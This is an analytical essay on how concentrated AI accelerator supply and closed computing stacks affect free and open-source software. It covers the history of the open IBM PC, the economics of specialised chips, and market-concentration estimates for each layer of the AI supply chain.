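# Concentrated AI Compute, Closed Computing Stacks and the Future of Open Software

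## General-purpose computers and what free software needs from them

A general-purpose computer can run any program its owner chooses, unlike a machine that its maker has built or locked for particular tasks. The personal computer (PC), which spread from the 1980s onward, is a familiar example. Developers wrote much of the software that anyone may copy and change on PCs. Large AI models, however, run at a useful speed mostly on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than an ordinary processor. The best-known accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPU, and a few companies supply most of them.

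Suppose someone has a translation program on a home computer and wants to run it, adapt it to a local dialect and give a friend the adapted copy. An older version would have worked on any PC. The current one contains a large AI model that runs very slowly on an ordinary processor, so the owner buys an accelerator. The accelerator needs a driver from its maker, and the program calls routines that work only on that maker's chips. The friend has another brand of chip and cannot run the copy. The program's licence grants the same permissions as before, but the program has become harder to run and share because of the hardware and software it depends on. This may be a temporary inconvenience, or free software may be losing something it needs.

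### From chip to model

A program's stack is the set of layers it depends on. At the bottom, the chip carries out instructions. Firmware, a program stored on the device, starts the hardware and controls its basic functions. A driver turns the operating system's general requests into commands for a particular chip, and the operating system, such as Windows or Linux, divides memory, storage and processor time among programs. Libraries are collections of ready-made routines; the ones that matter most for AI multiply large tables of numbers quickly. A framework, such as PyTorch, is built on these libraries so programmers don't have to write those routines by hand. The model is at the top. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the system gives useful output.

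When different companies supply different layers, their products need interoperability, the ability to work together through known interfaces. One company can also own several successive layers, such as chip, cloud and model, which is called vertical integration. In a closed stack, one company controls the layers, and others cannot inspect, change or replace them separately. Many systems are only partly closed. For example, a free operating system can run on top of firmware that only the chip's maker has read.

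### What free software licences cover

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed copies. "Free" refers to liberty, so sellers may charge for free software. "Open source" refers to nearly the same programs, with a more practical emphasis. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten criteria for licences, which must, for instance, allow modified versions and may not exclude any person or field of work.

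Both definitions offer little to the friend whose chip cannot run the program. The GNU Project interprets freedom 0 to mean that nobody forbids or stops people from making a program run. It treats whether the program can function in a given technical environment as a separate matter. A program that works only on one maker's accelerators can therefore be free software. The GNU Project does object to devices that accept the manufacturer's modified versions of a program but reject the owner's, a practice it calls "tivoization". It holds that the freedom to change a program is then a pretence, and that the compiled program on such a device is not free software even if its source code is. So the definition addresses locked devices, but not hardware that people cannot afford or that cannot run the program.

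These ideas are even harder to apply to AI models, because a model has no source code in the usual sense. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if its developer has not published the data or training code. The Open Source Initiative regards releasing the parameters alone as a partial step, because others can adapt and deploy the model but cannot reproduce it or trace where a fault entered. The Initiative's standard, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires an open source AI release to include the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data that the developer may lawfully share, and a detailed description of the remaining data. When volunteers tested existing systems against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

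Developers still disagree about whether a truly open model must come with its training data. Many think it must, while others doubt that anyone can practically distribute such enormous datasets (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). Meanwhile, developers have rapidly adopted open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

The Open Source Initiative requires training code for AI, though it never required free compilers (the tools that turn source code into something a chip can execute) for ordinary software. Its guidance explains that compilers follow common standards and training code does not. Programmers had generally accepted that they could write open source software with proprietary tools. This was reasonable as long as the layers below the program, including the hardware, were standard enough for one supplier's tool to replace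 another's.

### How the PC made free software possible

The PC had that property largely because IBM was in a hurry. In 1980 it gave a small team a year to bring out a computer for small businesses and households at about $1,500, when its nearest existing product cost $9,000. Until then, IBM had designed and made almost everything it sold. The team decided that only off-the-shelf parts would meet the deadline and the price, so it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. It also published the circuit designs and source code to help other companies build add-ons and write programs. The machine went on sale in 1981 at $1,565 with 16 kilobytes of memory and no disk drive; a display, two drives and a printer added nearly $3,000. More than 750 software packages were available within a year.

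The only proprietary chip on the IBM PC's main circuit board held the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. According to ITPro's *The true story behind the IBM Personal Computer*, the industry already knew in 1980 that a rival could lawfully work out what such firmware did and write its own. Microsoft had also kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers. Compaq soon released a machine that ran IBM PC software. Other makers followed, and customers could change supplier without giving up their programs.

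After 1987, PCs with Intel's 386 chip gave individual programmers their first affordable home machines comparable to minicomputers, the mid-sized computers that institutions used, according to Eric Raymond's *The Proprietary-Unix Era*. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, bought one in January 1991, with 4 megabytes of memory and a 40-megabyte disk (Linux Journal, *Happy Birthday, Linus*). That August, in *What would you like to see most in minix?*, Torvalds (1991) told an internet newsgroup that he was writing a free operating system for "386(486) AT clones" as a hobby. Two GNU programs, a command shell and a compiler, already ran on the system, which became Linux.

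Torvalds did not need permission from IBM, Intel or the company that assembled his PC to replace its operating system, and neither did anyone who later installed Linux on a machine sold with Windows. In his post to the newsgroup, he asked which features people wanted and said the system was not portable, because it relied on capabilities specific to the 386 and supported only the type of hard disk he owned. These limits mattered less because the PC had become a common standard. Dozens of manufacturers sold similar machines, so the first Linux could run on computers from different makers, and portability to other kinds of chip could wait.

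The PC was never fully open. Its usual operating system was proprietary, and Microsoft dominated that layer for two decades, but the important thing was that owners could remove it. Openness also hurt IBM, whose share of the PC market fell from roughly 80% in 1982–83 to 20% a decade later. That gives any company that now controls a popular computing platform a good reason not to publish its designs.

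### Two warnings from 2011 and 2012

Thirty years after the IBM PC, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, argued in MIT Technology Review's *The Personal Computer Is Dead* that software was turning from a product into a service. Users had once bought an operating system every few years, but now they and the developers who wrote programs for it were entering a continuing relationship with its vendor, and power was moving to the vendor. Zittrain had described the shift in a 2008 book and attributed it to a desire for security and convenience.

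Zittrain's main example was the iPhone. Apple allowed no outside programs on it in 2007, and from 2008 allowed them only through its own App Store, where it vetted each one and took 30% of the price. Zittrain noted that Microsoft had faced years of antitrust litigation for favouring its own web browser, but had never decided which programs could run on Windows or taken a cut of other companies' sales. He expected the App Store model to spread back to the PC. The new Mac App Store already had similar restrictions, including terms that ruled out free software licences. He also expected censorship to get easier, since a government could send a few notices to a handful of gatekeepers instead of pursuing each publisher.

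Zittrain conceded that Apple had approved hundreds of thousands of apps, that malware was a real problem, and that owners of Android phones could install programs without going through Google's store. He replied that defaults steer people, because one or two extra clicks are enough to put a user off, and that in 2010 the deals setting Firefox's default search engine brought in 97% of its maker's revenue. The forecast about censorship had weaker support. In his examples, Apple rejected a political cartoonist's app but then relented, and removed a religious group's app after a petition. In both cases the company yielded to the public, with no government involved.

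In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk in Berlin, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that legislators regulate computers badly because they think in terms of features. That approach works tolerably well for cars, because a car is still a car if hands-free phones are banned from it. He compared a computer instead to a wheel, which nobody tries to redesign so that bank robbers can't use it for getaways. Engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwelcome one. They can only build a complete computer and add hidden software that watches for the forbidden program and stops it. Doctorow described such an "appliance" as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". He cited the 6 million audio CDs on which Sony had placed concealed software, and Nintendo's 3DS console, which checked its firmware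 and disabled itself if it found signs of tampering.

Doctorow predicted that the fight over copying music and films would be followed by a larger one over computers themselves. As software entered radios, cars, 3D printers and medical devices, industries far more powerful than Hollywood would ask for computers unable to run programs that threatened their interests. He expected such controls to fail against determined offenders and to put surveillance tools on everyone else's machines.

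Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, asked what would follow if owners won control of their computers. He did not object to security chips that verify software as a machine starts. Under what he called "lockdown", the maker decides whose software the chip will accept, whereas under "certainty" the owner decides and the chip accurately reports what is about to run. He saw a harder problem in people's increasing use of computers that belong to someone else, such as an employer, a school, a car-rental firm or a lender. Owners' rights do not protect these users and can be used against them. He sketched one remedy, a public computer that would set aside its owner's system, start the visitor's own and erase the visitor's system afterwards, but admitted that he had no general solution.

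Doctorow's argument depends on every appliance containing an ordinary processor, which was true of the phones, consoles and cars he had in mind. An accelerator differs because some of its limits are built into the circuits, and unlocking it cannot remove them. Both men also assumed that capable hardware would stay cheap and plentiful, and their warnings are about who controls a machine that people already have.

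### Four conditions for an open platform

The history of the PC and the two warnings suggest four conditions for an open platform. These are working criteria that no standards body has adopted, and a platform can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | A system that meets it | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| People can buy the machine | The IBM PC of 1981, on sale in ordinary shops | A server in a cloud company's data centre, which customers can only rent |
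| Its owner decides what runs on it | The 1991 PC on which Torvalds wrote his own operating system | The iPhone of 2011, which took apps only from Apple's store |
| Each layer is documented and replaceable | The IBM PC, with published circuit designs and firmware that rivals could rewrite | The Nintendo 3DS, which disabled itself if someone altered its firmware |
| Programs can move to other makers' machines | The IBM PC, whose software also ran on Compaq's computer | The iPhone of 2011, whose owners could not take their apps to Android |

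A machine can satisfy some of these and not others. The owner of the accelerator in the translation example bought it from a shop and may load any program on it, but nobody except the vendor can replace its driver, and the routines work on only one brand. A customer who rents a cloud server may be able to install Linux and later move the same program to a rival provider, but doesn't own the server.

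Doctorow's second talk exposes a gap in the yardstick. It protects people who own their computers, but people who reach AI through a company's service are using a machine whose owner sets the terms. Stewart Brand, who summarised the talk, reported that Doctorow would prefer anyone in that position to keep a computer of their own, with its own processor and storage. For AI, how much that advice helps depends on the hardware an individual can buy.

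## Why computing is moving to specialised chips

The hardware that individuals can buy depends on which chips manufacturers find worth making. From the 1970s, these were usually universal processors, or CPUs, which can carry out any calculation a program describes. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a working paper from MIT and RWTH Aachen University, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argued that CPUs owed this position to a cycle of sales and investment, and that the cycle had begun to reverse.

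Thompson and Spanuth use "general purpose" in an economic sense, meaning that nearly everyone used a similar computing platform and so benefited when it improved. They expect users to move onto different chips and stop benefiting from one another's progress, but they do not expect computers to lose the ability to run particular programs. The journal version (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes a "fast lane" of applications with powerful specialised processors and a "slow lane" stuck on general ones that barely improve.

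### How buyers paid for faster processors

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel instead built a universal processor, the 4004, and programmed it to act as a calculator. Released in 1971, the 4004 was the first commercial chip to hold such a processor, and new software could adapt it to other jobs. Sales to new kinds of customer paid for better chips, which attracted more customers. PC sales grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories over roughly a decade.

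Specialised chips could always do certain jobs faster, but cheaper CPUs soon caught up with them. Thompson and Spanuth contrast this with electric motors, which did not improve fast enough for one design to suit every job. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, so the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal motor for $11.50 that households could attach to several appliances. Appliances now have their own motors, and a blender's is about 350 times as powerful as a hand-held fan's.

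Around 2005, shrinking a chip's transistors stopped making it run much faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and only 8% in 2008–2013. Customers began keeping their PCs for five or six years instead of four. The cost of a leading-edge factory climbed to about $7 billion, and the number of companies that owned one fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16. Chipmakers had to cover these larger costs with fewer sales, which slowed improvement further.

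Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, gave heavy users of computing a reason to move away from general-purpose chips. It consists largely of simple multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. The Intel CPU in Thompson and Spanuth's comparison performs 28 calculations at once, while Nvidia's P100, a GPU, performs 3,584 at about a third of the clock speed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, which its creators trained on GPUs, won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's best entry. The next year Google estimated that it would have to double its data centres if each user used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed the first TPU, a chip that handled only neural networks, in 15 months.

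### When a custom chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth calculate when a specialised chip is worth buying. A buyer can purchase one specialised chip, or spend the same money on a series of ordinary chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip starts out faster but never improves. It is the better purchase if it does more total work than the ordinary chips would over the same years.

In their model any chip costs $50 to make. An ordinary chip sells in such numbers that its share of the design and factory costs adds only another $50, and its owner replaces it every four years. A specialised chip costs about $30 million to develop, even with older manufacturing technology, and its buyers must split that sum between them. If N is the number of specialised chips, T the years that the money would last in ordinary chips, and λ the yearly improvement in ordinary chips, then:

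T = 2 × (1 + 600,000 / N)

break-even speed advantage = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

The 600,000 figure is $30 million divided by $50. The second formula gives the average performance of the ordinary chips over T years, as a multiple of the first ordinary chip's performance. The sales volumes below are Thompson and Spanuth's, and the years in brackets follow from the first formula.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed when CPUs improve 8% a year |
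|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 (16 years) | 15,000 (82 years) |
| 10 times | 167,000 (9 years) | 27,000 (46 years) |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 (3 years) | 81,000 (17 years) |

When CPUs improve by 8% a year, a specialised chip that is ten times faster than an ordinary one needs about 27,000 buyers to match the value of ordinary chips. Each buyer pays about $1,111 towards development and $50 for manufacture, or $1,161 in all. The same money buys between 11 and 12 ordinary chips at $100 each, enough for 46 years of replacements. Over that time, the ordinary chips average just under ten times the performance of the first one, about the same as the specialised chip. If CPUs improved by 48% a year, ordinary chips would be ten times faster within six years, so far more buyers would have to share the development cost.

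Nobody keeps a chip for 46 years, which weakens the estimate. If owners instead replace both kinds every four years and can spread the work over several ordinary chips, a specialised chip that costs n times as much as an ordinary one has to be n times as fast. A tenfold speed advantage then pays off at about 32,000 chips and a twofold one at 200,000. The figure for a tenfold advantage holds up, but the slowdown in CPUs no longer affects the result, which depends only on volume and the size of the advantage. The model also omits electricity costs, which favour specialised chips.

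Users who switch to specialised chips tend to stay, because they will hesitate to pay again to rewrite their software for general-purpose ones. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that, at $11 a line, adapting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and adapting one the size of Microsoft Office costs about $500 million.

Some users can't switch to specialised chips. Databases process transactions in an order that chip designers cannot predict, so they are poorly suited to specialised hardware. Climate modellers could use specialised chips but are too few to pay for them. Thompson and Spanuth expected cloud companies to help small users by pooling their demand. Google was already renting out TPUs in 2018, which gave small users the speed of specialised chips but not ownership of them.

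Custom AI chips now compete mainly with GPUs, which improve much faster than CPUs did after 2008. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year, almost exactly the peak rate for CPUs. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. If a GPU replaces the ordinary chip in the formula, a custom chip with a twofold advantage needs about a million buyers. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the formula's dollar figures date from 2018 and are far too low for today's accelerators. Few companies operate on such a scale. Lee and Kuo of the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported a forecast of 3.3 million TPUs for 2026.

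### The hardware lottery

The available chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but networks with many layers were impractical on CPUs, which handle one instruction after another and spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Most of the specialised machines built in those years were designed for the logic-based programs then dominant in AI, and the few neural-network chips died out because there was no consumer market to fund new versions.

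The specialised chip that eventually worked was the GPU, which was made for video games. Researchers began running neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s and found that they needed far less hardware. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a system that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Outsiders discovered this use because they could get hold of GPUs and experiment. Such discoveries are less likely with a chip that stays inside its designer's data centres.

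Hooker's evidence that specialisation now holds back new ideas is weaker. It rests largely on capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which engineers had optimised for multiplying large tables of numbers. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. A network that runs slowly may also be a worse network. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chip designers optimise for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and may leave alternatives such as text diffusion without efficient hardware.

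Researchers can influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms and tools for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a market to build for. Hooker reports a roughly similar case. Researchers found they could shrink networks by deleting many of their connections, but existing chips could not take advantage of this, and manufacturers then began to sell chips that could. But this technique had obvious commercial value. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which remains an obstacle for ideas without such value.

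### Custom chips and GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Custom chips are gaining on GPUs, though how quickly depends on what is counted. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, expected shipments of custom AI chips to pass those of GPUs in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts the crossover for 2027, with custom chips making up 15.3 million of 26 million shipments. Its growth rates imply about 7.2 million of 15.8 million for 2026.

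GPUs have a much larger lead when measured by number of servers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) puts servers with custom chips at 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. According to TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*, Google is the only large cloud company buying more custom-chip servers than GPU servers, and GPUs account for nearly 60% of Amazon's purchases.

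Computing power is probably the most useful measure, since one chip may do several times the work of another. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* converts each maker's shipments into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 GPUs. In the last quarter of 2025, GPUs from Nvidia and AMD supplied about 70% of the total, and Google's and Amazon's chips a little over a quarter. Epoch AI uses a similar conversion and warns that it reflects arithmetic speed but not differences in memory and software.

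Nvidia has also held its ground in inference, the running of trained models, even though such repetitive work seems suited to narrow chips. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described its dominance as spreading from training into inference. Nvidia has responded to the competition partly with a specialised chip of its own. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and memory. It then generates its output one piece at a time, and the delay at this stage comes mostly from moving data. Nvidia's new systems use GPUs for the first stage and, for much of the second, the Groq 3, a chip with only 500 megabytes of very fast memory.

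These figures support half of Thompson and Spanuth's thesis. AI did move into a fast lane, and companies with enough demand are moving on from GPUs to narrower chips. But they expected specialised chips to mostly use older manufacturing technology, so that the money for miniaturisation would run out. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be worthwhile. AI chips have since helped to pay for later generations. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Amazon's Trainium3 is a 3-nanometre chip, and Google's Axion, an ordinary CPU, is reportedly made with the same generation of technology.

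Demand for general-purpose machines hasn't collapsed either. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) expected Google and Microsoft to buy more general-purpose servers, because growing use of AI services also creates ordinary computing work. Some AI spending now benefits CPUs, an effect missing from the cycle Thompson and Spanuth described. But these are purchases by cloud companies, so they are weak evidence that home computers benefit too.

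### Specialised is not the same as closed

How specialised a chip is and how much control its owner has over it are separate questions. The Nintendo 3DS, one of Doctorow's examples, contained an ordinary processor, but Nintendo locked the device. RISC-V, by contrast, is an openly published instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. It lets chip designers add their own commands (Lin, Pao and colleagues, *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026), so a company can build a specialised chip on an instruction set that anyone may read.

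Accelerators vary in the same way. GPU owners can write new programs for their chips, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. According to figures Nvidia compiled, GPUs speed up plasma physics fivefold and one molecular-dynamics program 34-fold, although Thompson and Spanuth note that most software cannot run on them. Google's TPU is more specialised, but Google can still document and sell it. Whether outsiders can buy, inspect and reprogram a chip is mostly a business decision.

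Lin and colleagues describe an extreme case of specialisation, a chip from the company Taalas that holds a single model permanently in its circuits and answers about ten times as fast as a GPU. Someone using a translation program might want such a chip because it would work at home without a cloud service. But nobody could alter the copy of the model in the chip, even if the model's parameters were public.

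Specialisation also makes it harder to take advantage of openness. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and the line ended three years later, partly because it was hard to program. Free software projects face the same difficulty with every new kind of chip, even a fully documented one, and need someone who has both the chip and the skill to program it. Specialisation therefore most directly affects the fourth condition, that programs can move to other makers' machines.

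### Will the industry split into layers?

Thompson and Spanuth predicted that users would split across different chips. Lin and colleagues expect the AI industry itself to divide into model designers, manufacturers and the platforms through which people use AI, as the chip industry did. Chip companies such as Intel once designed and manufactured their own products. TSMC, which opened in 1987, manufactured other companies' designs, which allowed firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm to design chips without owning a factory. ARM later licensed processor designs without making any chips. Lin and colleagues compare today's AI industry, in which Nvidia owns both the chips and the software, to the first of these stages. The chip industry took 40 years to divide, and they think AI might need ten.

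*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) predicts a similar split among AI agents, with small specialist suppliers each contributing one skill. Both forecasts are compatible with the fragmentation of computing, since many incompatible chips could exist whether each stack has a single owner or every layer has a different one.

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which Lin and colleagues count as early signs of the split, look more like signs of integration. A cloud company that begins designing its own chips owns another layer of the stack, and Google also makes the models that run on its chips. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) predicts that the boundary between chip company and cloud provider will disappear, because automated chip design improves with measurements from chips in use, and cloud companies with millions of accelerators have data that no outsider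 can obtain. Traditional chip makers have more experience in checking that a design can be manufactured, so each side has a reason to acquire what the other has.

The chip industry could split into companies specialising in different layers because the boundaries between those layers were settled. *Academia x Industry* (2026) recounts how design software captured the expertise needed to lay out a chip, while ready-made blocks for functions such as USB spared designers from inventing them again. It regards the equivalent for AI in chip design as an open question, because the models, tools and frameworks are changing too fast. Lin and colleagues make the same point about the whole AI industry, arguing that integrated companies keep their advantage until common interfaces settle. They also acknowledge that a model differs from a chip because anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them at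 almost no cost. Developers who want to be paid therefore have a motive to sell only access to the model or to tie its parameters to particular hardware, and both keep layers closed.

A split would not guarantee competition within each layer. Chip design and manufacturing had been separate businesses for about 15 years when the number of companies able to make leading-edge chips began to fall from 25 to four.

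## Who supplies AI compute and which layers the suppliers own

The chip industry has divided into many steps, but at several of them buyers have only one or two suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory. Nvidia designs most accelerators, and five companies own most of the machines that contain them. Some of these companies have also expanded into neighbouring layers, where they may compete with their customers.

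### Concentration at each layer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly has the maximum HHI of 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies has an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large companies most of the weight. A company with a 90% share contributes 8,100, while the other 10% of the market can add at most 100, if a single rival holds all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value. Since 2023, US competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

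Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for the layers that AI depends on, using data available in July 2026. The last column here follows from that index.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (largest three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
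| Chip design software | 74% (largest three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor | 57% (largest company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography, which prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all the high-bandwidth memory. If the largest has a 57% share and the other two split the rest evenly, the index is 57² + 21.5² + 21.5², or about 4,174, as shown in the table.

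Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest near the user, where regulators pay most attention, and severe further up the supply chain, where competition law can do little. A competition authority can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it can't create a second maker of EUV machines. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) earlier described every layer as increasingly concentrated. Akimitsu and Narechania agree about hardware but differ about cloud services and models.

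Akimitsu's figures for those two layers are also the least certain. The model figure comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Such a service especially suits developers who want to switch between models, and its traffic leaves out people who use a chatbot in its maker's own app. The cloud figure covers revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and databases. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Split equally among the five, that share would add only about 1,000 to the index, so this layer may also fall below the 1,800 mark.

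The figures for chip production depend on how narrowly Akimitsu defines each market. The packaging figure covers CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own method, so TSMC is bound to have a very large share. Akimitsu defends the narrow definitions by arguing that chip designers have few or no alternatives to that step. The index also tends to understate concentration, because Akimitsu squares only the shares of companies named in the data.

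Akimitsu warns that concentration is not the same as market power, the ability to raise prices without losing too many customers. A company may have a large share because its product is better. It may also be unable to exploit that share if rivals can enter easily or if its customers are big enough to bargain. National figures can mislead too. One study Akimitsu cites found that concentration in narrowly defined US product markets fell between 1994 and 2019, while broader measures rose.

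The harm that a dominant supplier can do also depends on how much its product contributes to the buyer's costs. If θ is an input's share of the cost of a product, then:

percentage rise in the product's cost ≈ θ × percentage rise in the input's price

Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, for an HHI of 9,804. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise would barely matter. The danger is that supply stops, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Accelerators are a much larger expense. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so a 10% rise in server prices would add about 6% to the total. Nvidia's customers therefore have reason to worry about its prices as well as its willingness to supply them.

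### Nvidia's share of accelerators

Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of accelerators, but doesn't calculate an index for them. The source of the 86% figure is unclear, because Akimitsu attributes it in one place to a 2021 report on the chip supply chain and in another to unnamed analysts. The figure needs checking against other estimates.

*Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reported industry estimates that Nvidia had around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Nvidia's share at about 90%. Neither article explains whether its figure is based on revenue, chips or computing power. Epoch AI, which counts computing power, puts Nvidia's share at just over 60%. In TrendForce's forecast for 2026, which counts servers, Nvidia and all other GPU makers together have at most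 72%.

Prices probably explain part of the gap. A high-end Nvidia accelerator sells for about $30,000 at a profit margin of about 75%, according to 虎嗅网, which implies that it costs about $7,500 to make. If cloud companies make an equally fast chip for their own use at the same cost, and each kind makes up half of all accelerators, Nvidia supplies 50% of the computing power but receives 80% of the spending ($30,000 of every $37,500). The real gap is smaller because cloud companies also pay a profit margin to the firms that help them make their chips. Still, Nvidia's share of revenue will tend to be higher than its share of computing power, and the 80% and 90% figures may well be revenue shares.

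The computing-power figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100s by comparing 8-bit calculations per second, so Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. If Nvidia's estimated share is 60% but its rivals actually shipped 1.5 times as much as Epoch AI thinks, Nvidia's share falls to 50%. Nvidia alone would still add 2,500 to the HHI, so the accelerator market is highly concentrated on any of these estimates.

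An estimate of who controls the world's AI computing power should include the TPUs that Google keeps for itself. For a university that wants to buy an accelerator, the relevant figure is Nvidia's share of the chips on sale, which is higher than its share of the total.

Nvidia's margin is more direct evidence of market power than its market share. According to 虎嗅网, Nvidia's margin is about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. Some of that gap may reflect a better product or a temporary shortage, but Nvidia's customers, which include some of the world's richest companies, have not been able to bargain prices down close to the cost of production.

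### China's separate market

Nvidia's position is much weaker in China, because the US government bans the export of its most advanced chips there. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia had 34% of Chinese data-centre accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, giving it a 28% share. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Summing the squares of these six shares gives an HHI of at least 2,039, which is above the US mark but far below Nvidia's contribution alone to any of the worldwide estimates.

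These shares count chips without adjusting for speed. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had included, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网 [Phoenix News], 2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese designers held more than half of their home market but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. Chinese developers are trying to change this. Koh reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that it is developing programming tools with Huawei.

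Competition inside China does little to help buyers elsewhere, because Chinese chipmakers mainly serve their home market. Chinese AI models spread abroad more easily than Chinese chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies. But Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, so its developer does not need to own the accelerators that serve its users.

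### Cloud companies that design chips

Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI counts both the TPUs and the Nvidia chips that Google buys. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom. Meta and OpenAI also work with Broadcom on their own accelerators, and OpenAI's is called Jalapeno.

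A cloud company that designs its own chip can avoid Nvidia's margin, but it still depends on the concentrated layers further up the supply chain. Broadcom may become a new bottleneck as it gains customers. The development cost has to be spread over so many chips that designing one is practical only for very large companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reaches the same conclusion.

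Even these companies still buy from Nvidia. By TrendForce's count, Google buys more servers with custom chips than servers with GPUs, yet 虎嗅网 reports that companies such as Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia products. The high price of Nvidia's servers could explain the difference.

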